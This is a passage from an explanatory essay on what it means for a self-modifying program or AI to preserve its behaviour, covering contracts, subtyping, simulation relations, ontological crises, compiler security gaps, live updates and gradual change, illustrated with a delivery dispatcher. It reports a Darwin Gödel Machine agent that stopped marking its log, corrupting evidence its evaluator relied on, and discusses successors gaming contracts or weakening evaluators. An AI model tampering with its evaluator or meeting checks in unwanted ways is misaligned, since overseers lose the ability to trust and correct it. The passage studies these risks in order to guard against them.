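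It is less clear how such losses build up over a long series of changes. Gong and colleagues note that many of the studies they cite show a failure at one point, or after one kind of change, without showing that it gets worse from version to version. Two descendants that share a fault may have inherited it, or each may have developed it independently because they use the same model. Researchers would have to trace the changes and test the descendants separately to tell which happened.

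### AI systems in AI laboratories

The leading laboratories use AI on a much larger scale than these experiments do, and they don't keep the weights fixed, because they aim to build better models. Anthropic reports that AI wrote more than 80% of its merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before it released a preview of its coding agent in February 2025. As Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues note, Anthropic also reports that its engineers increasingly give Claude a goal and let it choose the method.

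Anthropic measured this itself, and the share of code Claude writes isn't the same as its share of development. If an engineer chooses an experiment and Claude writes the whole program for it, Claude has written all the code but hasn't decided what to investigate. People at Anthropic still set the goals and review the code. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people chose the tasks and wrote the scoring program, but no person approved the individual changes.

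## What would a realistic definition of preserved behaviour contain?

A benchmark score gives little information about which old behaviours survive a change, while the rule of proper modification allows improvements only in speed and memory use. A usable definition has to fall between the two. We can add requirements one at a time and test each on the delivery company's dispatcher, whose faster distance routine gave its route planner more time and moved the pharmacy from second stop to fifth.

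### Contracts instead of identical outputs

A *contract* states what a component may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its outputs. A sorting routine might assume that it receives a list whose entries it can compare, and guarantee that it returns the same entries in sorted order. The forum commenter's two sorting methods, which arrange tied items differently, both meet this contract. Any program that relies only on the contract works with either method.

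*A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (Liskov and Wing, 1994) gives rules for deciding when one component can safely replace another. The basic requirement is that any property we can prove from the old component's specification must also hold for the new one. Matching formats is not enough, because a stack and a queue can both have "put" and "get" commands, but a stack returns the newest item and a queue returns the oldest. A format check would accept either in place of the other, even though a program that expects a stack would probably fail with a queue.

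Two of their rules matter most here:

- The replacement must accept every input that the old contract allowed, though it may accept more.
- On those inputs, it must guarantee everything that the old contract guaranteed, though it may guarantee more.

Liskov and Wing use the example of a "bag", whose "get" command may remove any item. A stack can replace a bag, because removing the last item added is one of the things a bag may do. But 32-bit integers can't replace 64-bit ones, because some calculations that used to succeed would fail. A rewrite that saves memory by storing numbers in half the space can therefore break the first rule.

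Suppose the dispatcher's contract assumes a list of at most 12 addresses, all on the street map, and guarantees either a route or a request for human help within 10 ms. A route must visit every address once, keep the courier within the legal driving hours, and reach the pharmacy within 15 minutes of departure. The old 31-minute route reached the pharmacy after 9 minutes. The new 27-minute route gets there after 24, which breaks the contract, so the new planner must not return it. If the best route that meets the guarantees takes 29 minutes, the company saves two minutes instead of four.

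A contract protects people only if they rely on nothing beyond what it promises. Suppose an employee enters the pharmacy's parcel first every morning, and the old sorting routine happened to leave parcels with the same deadline in the order they were entered. The pharmacy's parcel then always came first among those with its deadline, although no contract promised this. Liskov and Wing accept that users may draw conclusions only from what a specification states, so its writer has to include everything users need.

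### Allowing outputs to improve

The dispatcher could meet this contract by asking for help every time. Liskov and Wing deal only with safety properties, which they describe as "nothing bad happens". A program that does nothing useful can satisfy many of these, so the definition needs a second part that compares new outputs with old ones.

For each list of stops, the company could rank the possible answers. A route that meets the guarantees ranks above a request for help, which ranks above a route that breaks them. Among routes in the same group, a shorter one ranks higher. The new version's answer must then rank at least as high as the old version's. The company has to rank both answers by the old standard, with the same travel times, because a successor that could choose its own standard could make any answer look better.

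The company can prove this without knowing which routes the new planner will choose. The planner still tries its original 20 orders, so the old route is always among the candidates it ranks. The proof holds as long as checking the guarantees leaves enough time to try all 20.

The relation must also hold across a chain of changes. A rule that tolerates small losses doesn't meet this requirement, because the losses can add up, and a majority rule can be worse. Suppose the company accepts any change that improves two of three measures: driving time, the pharmacy's wait and fuel. It then makes three changes, each of which worsens a different measure by five units and improves the other two by one. All three measures end up three units worse than at the start.

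A *transitive* relation avoids this. If the third version is no worse than the second, and the second is no worse than the first, the third is no worse than the first. Liskov and Wing use something similar in their rules for objects that change over time. They describe a set that can only grow, so anything in it at one moment must be in it at every later moment. Their condition applies to any pair of earlier and later states, not only neighbouring ones.

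Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, doubts that any change is purely an improvement, since a gain in one area usually comes with a loss in another. He asks how to compare a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker. He also describes Matt Mahoney's definition of an *improving sequence*, in which each program scores higher than the last on the same numerical goal. A single score makes "better than" transitive, but somebody has to decide how much skill at chess is worth a given amount of skill at poker. The dispatcher's contract makes part of this decision easier because it limits the pharmacy's wait and lets the planner trade a later delivery for a shorter route within that limit.

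Writing all this down for a large program takes a lot of work. *Software Change Contracts*, by Yi, Qi and colleagues, proposes contracts that describe only the intended differences between two versions, so that programmers needn't specify features that stay the same. For the dispatcher, such a contract might state only that the order of stops may change if the route gets shorter. If everything it leaves out must stay the same, the contract protects even properties the programmer forgot, which an ordinary contract wouldn't. But a checker would also have to reject harmless changes that nobody thought to allow.

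### Covering the inputs that the successor will get

The contract allows far more lists than anyone could test, but the argument about the 20 original orders covers them all because it doesn't depend on the addresses. The argument also has to cover the planner's other input, time. If the planner's contract allows anything from 2 to 10 ms, the company must check what happens at 8 ms before installing the faster distance routine, even though the planner has never had more than 2 ms.

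When no such proof is available, the company can check the inputs it expects the successor to get. *Predicting Problems Caused by Component Upgrades* (McCamant and Ernst, 2003) describes a way to do this for components of larger systems. The technique predicts whether a supposedly compatible new version may change a system's behaviour, before anyone installs it. It considers how that system uses the component, because the same upgrade can be good for one system and bad for another.

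The same system can also move from one case to the other, for example when a distance routine that ignores ferry times starts to get island addresses. Whoever approves the routine should therefore record which inputs the approval covers, such as "mainland addresses only". The dispatcher can check each new list against this record and return to the old routine when a list includes addresses that the approval doesn't cover.

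Checking each list individually would miss some shifts in the inputs. Suppose the new version fails on 0.01% of short lists and 1% of long ones, and a fifth of all lists are long. It then fails on 0.21% of all lists. If the share of long lists rises to half, the failure rate rises to 0.51%. The company would therefore have to monitor the mix of lists as well, and repeat its tests when the mix changes.

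Cutting a self-modifying system off from new inputs would avoid this problem, but the system would then learn very little. Mahoney proved that the nth version of a program that improves itself in isolation contains at most about log n more information than the first. This is because anyone with the first version and the number n can recreate the nth version by running the process, and a number up to a million takes only 20 binary digits to write. Almost everything else a system learns has to come from the inputs that make its behaviour hard to check.

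### When the inputs change form

Suppose the next dispatcher takes map coordinates instead of street addresses. The old and new inputs are never equal, so we can't compare the two programs without a translation φ from coordinates to addresses. We also need a translation ψ for the outputs, from sequences of coordinates to sequences of addresses.

```
new input z      --- new program q --->   new output q(z)
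     |                                          |
     φ                                          ψ
     v                                          v
old input φ(z)   --- old program p --->   old output
```

We can get from the top left corner to the bottom right by running the new program and translating its output, or by translating the input and running the old program. The square *commutes* if both ways always give the same result, which means ψ(q(z)) = p(φ(z)). If we allow outputs to improve, the translated new output only has to be no worse than the old output.

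Liskov and Wing use such a translation from stacks to bags, discarding the order of the items. If we add 7 to a stack containing 3 and 5 and then discard the order, we get a bag containing 3, 5 and 7. We get the same bag if we discard the order first and then add 7.

For programs that store information from one step to the next, the equivalent is a *simulation relation*, which pairs states of the new program with states of the old one. The starting states must form a pair. Whenever the new program takes a step from a paired state, the old program must have one or more steps that look the same from outside and lead to another pair. This covers runs of any length because the programs are always in paired states when the next step begins. For an exact match, the same must hold with the programs' roles reversed.

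A poor translation can make this test worthless. If ψ turned every route into the single word "route", any two dispatchers would match. Some inputs may also have no counterpart. If the company starts delivering by drone to a clearing in a forest, there is no address to translate the coordinates into, and the old contract does not cover the delivery.

Something similar can happen to an agent's goals when it replaces its model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to things in the old model. For example, an agent might have to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, it can't tell which states meet its goal. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*. The designer could avoid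 it by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, but de Blanc rejects this because we care about the room rather than the readings, which the agent might manipulate.

His proposal is to translate each state of the new model into probabilities over states of the old one. If U is the old utility function, a new state gets the average of U over the old states it might correspond to. To choose the translation φ, together with a reverse translation φ⁻¹, de Blanc uses an approximate version of the commuting square. Let T₀ and T₁ be the old and new models' predictions for some action. The agent could translate a new state into the old model, predict the action's effect there and translate the result back. This should come close to the new model's own prediction:

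φ⁻¹ T₀ φ ≈ T₁

The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should predict similar sensor readings. A search program looks for the translations with the smallest total mismatch.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, then discovers it has five. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end with the corresponding old end and divided the new middle position about equally between the two old middle ones, so the agent still goes to the right-hand end. If its goal had been the second of the four positions, the new second position would have a value of 1 and the new third position a value of about 0.5, which also seems sensible.

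The search also found other solutions that it couldn't improve by small steps, so a less lucky run might have given the agent a different goal. De Blanc notes that the method is too slow for large models and that it assumes the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. A change from addresses to coordinates would break this assumption. The company's engineers can write a translation between the two formats by hand because they understand both, but it is much harder to write one for a model of the world that an AI has learned for itself.

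### Deciding what counts as output

Any comparison of outputs depends on what we count as an output. *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D'Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) describes a program that reads a secret key, uses it and then overwrites it with zero so that nobody can find it in memory later. No later instruction reads the zero, so an optimising compiler may remove the overwrite. Researchers have proved this optimisation correct, and the program returns the same results as before, but the key is still in memory.

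A program's running time can also reveal secrets. In another of their examples, a program does the same amount of arithmetic whether or not part of the key has a certain value, so that its running time doesn't reveal anything about the key. One branch repeats the same calculation three times, so the compiler rewrites it to do the calculation once and triple the result. Both branches still give the right answer, but one is now faster, and an attacker who times the program can tell which branch it took.

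D'Silva and colleagues trace such failures to the proofs' model of a computer, which includes the program's variables but leaves out running time and whatever remains in memory after a routine finishes. Work on compiler correctness usually leaves the choice of what to include implicit. D'Silva and colleagues make it explicit by defining equivalence relative to an observer. Suppose one program sets x to 5 and y to x + 1, and another sets x to 3 and y to x + 3. Both end with y = 6, so they are equivalent for an observer who sees only the final value of y, but not for one who also sees x.

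The dispatcher could have the same problem. Suppose the old version erased customers' addresses from memory after each decision. A system trying to save time could drop the erasure, since nothing reads the memory afterwards. The routes would stay the same and every address would still get its visit, so the contract so far would allow the change.

The company has to choose coarser properties to preserve, because if everything counted as output, including the exact running time, a faster program could never match a slower one. For example, it could require that the answer arrives within 10 ms, that no addresses remain in memory afterwards, and that the response time doesn't depend on who the customer is. Checking the last requirement means comparing two runs for different customers, because no single run can break it.

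Adding such properties can make checking much harder. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) studied the optimisation that removes useless overwrites. A checker can quickly verify that the optimisation left a program's results unchanged, but no algorithm can decide in every case whether it introduced a new leak. Even for programs with finitely many states, the problem is *PSPACE-hard*, which probably means that the time needed can grow exponentially. Their approximate method never introduces a leak, but it sometimes keeps an instruction that it could safely have removed. They also show that for several other optimisations, security follows from correctness, so the extra work isn't always necessary.

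Xu, Lu and colleagues write in *Silent Bugs Matter* that people often dispute who is responsible for these faults. Compiler developers expect programmers to know exactly what the language guarantees, while programmers may assume that their precautions will survive compilation. When a program optimises itself, its owners have to decide what counts as output before the first change, because the program may alter anything else.

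### Changing a program while it runs

So far, we have compared two complete programs. But a dispatcher that works all day may have to be updated while couriers are on the road. Suppose the old version sends a courier to the bakery, pharmacy, school, bank and garage, in that order. After the courier has made the first two stops, the company installs a new version, which uses the order school, bank, bakery, garage, pharmacy. If the new version receives only the number of completed stops, it continues from the third stop on its own list. The courier then visits the bakery and the pharmacy again and never gets to the school or the bank, even though each version visits every address when it runs alone.

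*A formal framework for on-line software version change* (Gupta, Jalote and Barua, 1996) develops a theory of such updates. Its condition, known as *reachability*, is that the updated program eventually reaches a state that the new version could have reached by itself. This allows corrections and new features, which a rule of identical behaviour would forbid. But the dispatcher meets this condition once the couriers have gone home and it starts the next day with an empty list, even though two customers didn't get their parcels.

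Hayden, Magill and colleagues (2012), in *Specifying and Verifying the Correctness of Dynamic Software Updates*, criticise reachability with the example of a file server whose new version limits the number of connections from one computer. If an update keeps existing connections open, as users would want, a computer may stay above the limit indefinitely, and the server may never reach a state that the new version could have reached. The update then fails the reachability condition. An update that disconnected every user would pass, although it would be no better than a restart.

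They conclude that no general rule can replace a description of what users should experience. Their specifications resemble tests in which some details, such as the stored values, can be anything. For a program that stores data, one specification has a user save a value, lets other users do whatever they like, and then requires that the first user can retrieve the same value, even if an update happened in between. Other specifications describe new behaviour that must work after the update, or cover cases where the form of the commands has changed.

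Hayden and colleagues check these by combining the old program, the new program and the code that transfers stored information into one program that can switch versions at any permitted point. Existing verification tools can then examine the combined program. Using this method, they found errors in the transfer code, including some they had not planted. Checking the combined program took about four times as long as checking a single version, and the method so far covers only programs that do one thing at a time.

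A suitable rule for the dispatcher is that every parcel on a van before the update is delivered exactly once, no matter when the update happens. The company could meet this rule by transferring the list of remaining stops instead of a count, or by allowing updates only at night.

### Protecting the evaluator

The evaluator is the set of tests, proofs and scoring rules that the company uses to decide whether to accept a change. If a change can weaken the evaluator unnoticed, the other requirements offer little protection afterwards. Yampolskiy mentions a difficulty that Hugo de Garis raised, which is that a self-improving system has no higher part to judge changes to its highest-level parts. Yampolskiy also expects harmless-looking errors to accumulate until the system misjudges its own successors.

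Making the evaluator's code read-only helps, but a system can still corrupt the evidence the evaluator uses. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine did this when it stopped marking its log. Suppose the dispatcher's evaluator uses the distance routine's travel times to calculate when the courier will reach the pharmacy. A faulty new routine that halves the true times would make a 24-minute trip appear to take 12 minutes, within the 15-minute limit. The evaluator should instead use the old routine's travel times or the couriers' recorded arrival times.

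An evaluator that never changes will eventually be too limited. The system could safely replace it with a stricter one, which accepts only changes the old one would have accepted, but a series of ever stricter evaluators may end up accepting nothing. A looser evaluator could accept useful designs that the old one couldn't judge, but the old one can't approve the replacement because it can't judge those designs. Löb's theorem creates a similar difficulty for a system that has to prove its own proofs reliable. The simplest rule is that people outside the system must approve any loosening of the evaluator, separately from other changes.

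### The combined definition

Let p be the old version and q its successor. Let p\*(x) be everything that counts as output when p handles x, including any timing and stored information the owners have chosen to count, and define q\*(z) in the same way for q handling z. A(x) means the contract allows input x, and G(x, o) means output o meets the contract's guarantees for x. We write o′ ⪰ o when o′ is no worse than o for the same input, and the relation ⪰ must be transitive. The translation φ turns new inputs into old ones, and ψ does the same for outputs.

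The change from p to q preserves behaviour if:

1. Every input that the contract allows still has a form that q accepts: for every x with A(x), there is a z with φ(z) = x.
2. The guarantees hold: for every z with A(φ(z)), G(φ(z), ψ(q\*(z))).
3. Outputs get no worse: for every such z, ψ(q\*(z)) ⪰ p\*(φ(z)).
4. The guarantees also hold for work in progress, at every point where the switch may happen and for every state that p can be in at that point.
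5. The evaluator, A, G, ⪰ and the choice of what counts as output stay the same, unless people outside the system separately approve a change to them.

For a guarantee that compares two runs, such as equal response times for all customers, G needs two inputs and two outputs.

Proper modification is the special case in which A allows every input, only the returned result counts, the inputs and outputs keep their form, and ⪰ means "equal to". Condition 3 then becomes q(x) = p(x) for every x. The general definition is less strict because each of these choices can be looser.

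The definition also works over many rounds. Every version has to meet the guarantees, so the thousandth meets them as fully as the first. Condition 3 carries over from one change to the next because ⪰ is transitive, provided the translations never turn a better output into a worse one. Outputs can still change a great deal over that span, as they should if the system is to improve.

The owners may be able to check conditions 2 and 3 only on a sample of the inputs the successor will get. If so, they must repeat the checks when those inputs change. Each check has some chance of missing a failure, so the owners need an error budget for missed failures.

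### Who decides which outputs matter?

The definition doesn't specify what A, G and ⪰ should contain. The company added the pharmacy's 15 minutes to the contract because we already knew the parcel would be late. A real company would probably find out when the pharmacist complained.

It could do somewhat better by running both versions on past lists and asking people to review the differences. The pharmacy's move from second stop to fifth would stand out, and someone could add a guarantee before the release. But people can review only a small share of the changes in a large system, and they can't review changes to outputs that nobody records.

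Bukatin (2024), in *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems*, argues that nobody could write a permanent list of the properties that should survive self-modification. He calls these properties "invariants" and expects people and AI systems to discover and refine them together as the systems develop. An invariant may hold only approximately, especially soon after someone formulates it. He adds that the process of choosing invariants must itself stay fair, since a rigged process might be as bad as none. He also thinks AI systems far more capable than people are unlikely to keep invariants that concern only people, so he suggests looking for broader ones from which human safety would follow.

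This conflicts with keeping the contract fixed, though less than it seems to. Adding a guarantee may make a system less useful but rarely makes it less safe, so the process for additions can be fairly relaxed. Most of the danger comes from removing guarantees, so those decisions need the strictest protection. Removal must still be possible, however, because the original list may contain mistakes. If the company had accidentally guaranteed that the pharmacy always comes last, a system that blocked every change to its contract would stop the company from correcting the error.

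### Meeting the contract in the wrong way

A program can meet its contract and still do something its owners would reject, as the file-server update that disconnects everyone does. The dispatcher's contract requires the parcel to reach the pharmacy within 15 minutes of the courier's departure. If a later version can also choose departure times, it could keep the courier at the depot all morning and send them out when the roads are empty. The route would be short and the parcel would arrive within the limit, 12 minutes after departure, but the pharmacy would get it three hours late.

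The company can add a guarantee about the time of day, but a better planner may find another gap. A planner that tries 80 orders is more likely to come across an unwanted solution than one that tries 20. A contract that worked well for the old version may therefore fail for its successor even though nobody has weakened it. Condition 3 rejects any answer that is worse by the old standard, but it wouldn't help here, because the old standard measures only driving time and the old version never had a choice of departure time.

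When a successor gains control over something new, the owners should therefore review both the contract and the successor's compliance with it. This won't catch every gap, but new gaps are likely at that point.

### The cost of stricter checks

Every guarantee rules out some improvements. Because of the pharmacy's guarantee, the company saved only two of the four minutes it could have. Checks also take time and computing power, which puts a careful developer at a disadvantage in a race.

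How much improvement the owners must give up depends heavily on how precisely they can state what they want to protect. Someone worried about secret keys could turn off all compiler optimisation, but D'Silva and colleagues cite a slowdown of about five times. They would prefer to find and disable only the optimisations that cause harm in a given context. Similarly, a guarantee about the pharmacy restricts only routes that include it, while requiring all stops to keep their old positions would rule out every better route.

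### Would gradual change make preservation easier?

Bukatin mainly proposes making changes gradual. He conjectures that this makes invariants easier to keep, for two reasons. A slightly different version is unlikely to have an overwhelming advantage over the current one, so the current one can still respond if something goes wrong. A small difference is also easier to reason about than a completely new design. The second reason resembles the case for trust regions in reinforcement learning.

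He suggests that developers run a new component slowly at first and speed it up as they gain confidence. They could also install it in only a few copies of the system and keep some old copies running unchanged. In suitable neural networks, they could multiply a new part's outputs by a small number and gradually increase that number. This last method doesn't suit every program, because some outputs, such as a new route, can't be scaled down.

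At a quarter of its full speed, the new distance routine takes 8 ms, just like the old one. The planner then gets its usual 2 ms and chooses the same routes as before, so the trial would find no problem. At half speed, the routine takes 4 ms and the planner gets 6 ms. At full speed, the planner gets 8 ms. If the company raised the speed in small steps and checked the routes at each one, it would see them begin to change and could stop when the pharmacy's deliveries started to slip. The company has to repeat its checks at every step because the results at one speed don't guarantee anything about the next.

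Individual outputs can still change abruptly when the overall change is gradual. One more millisecond of planning time may move the pharmacy from second stop to fifth on a given list. Across thousands of lists, though, only some will change at each step, so there are fewer differences to examine at a time.

Smaller steps also mean more steps, so Bukatin wants the chance of disaster per step to fall quickly enough to keep the total risk low. He points out that a successor may be less committed than its predecessor to preserving the invariants in its own successors, so this commitment must itself be an invariant. Condition 5 is meant to require this, but it relies on people outside the system still being able to judge what they are asked to approve.

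Bukatin presents his proposal as a sketch for future research and reports no experiments that test it. When he looked for earlier work on the invariants of self-modifying systems, he found little apart from MIRI's research and a rarely cited paper from 1995. His conjecture would be fairly easy to test on agents that already rewrite their own code. Researchers could give two groups of these agents the same improvements, one in many small steps and the other in a few large ones, and count the tasks each group could solve at the start but not at the end.
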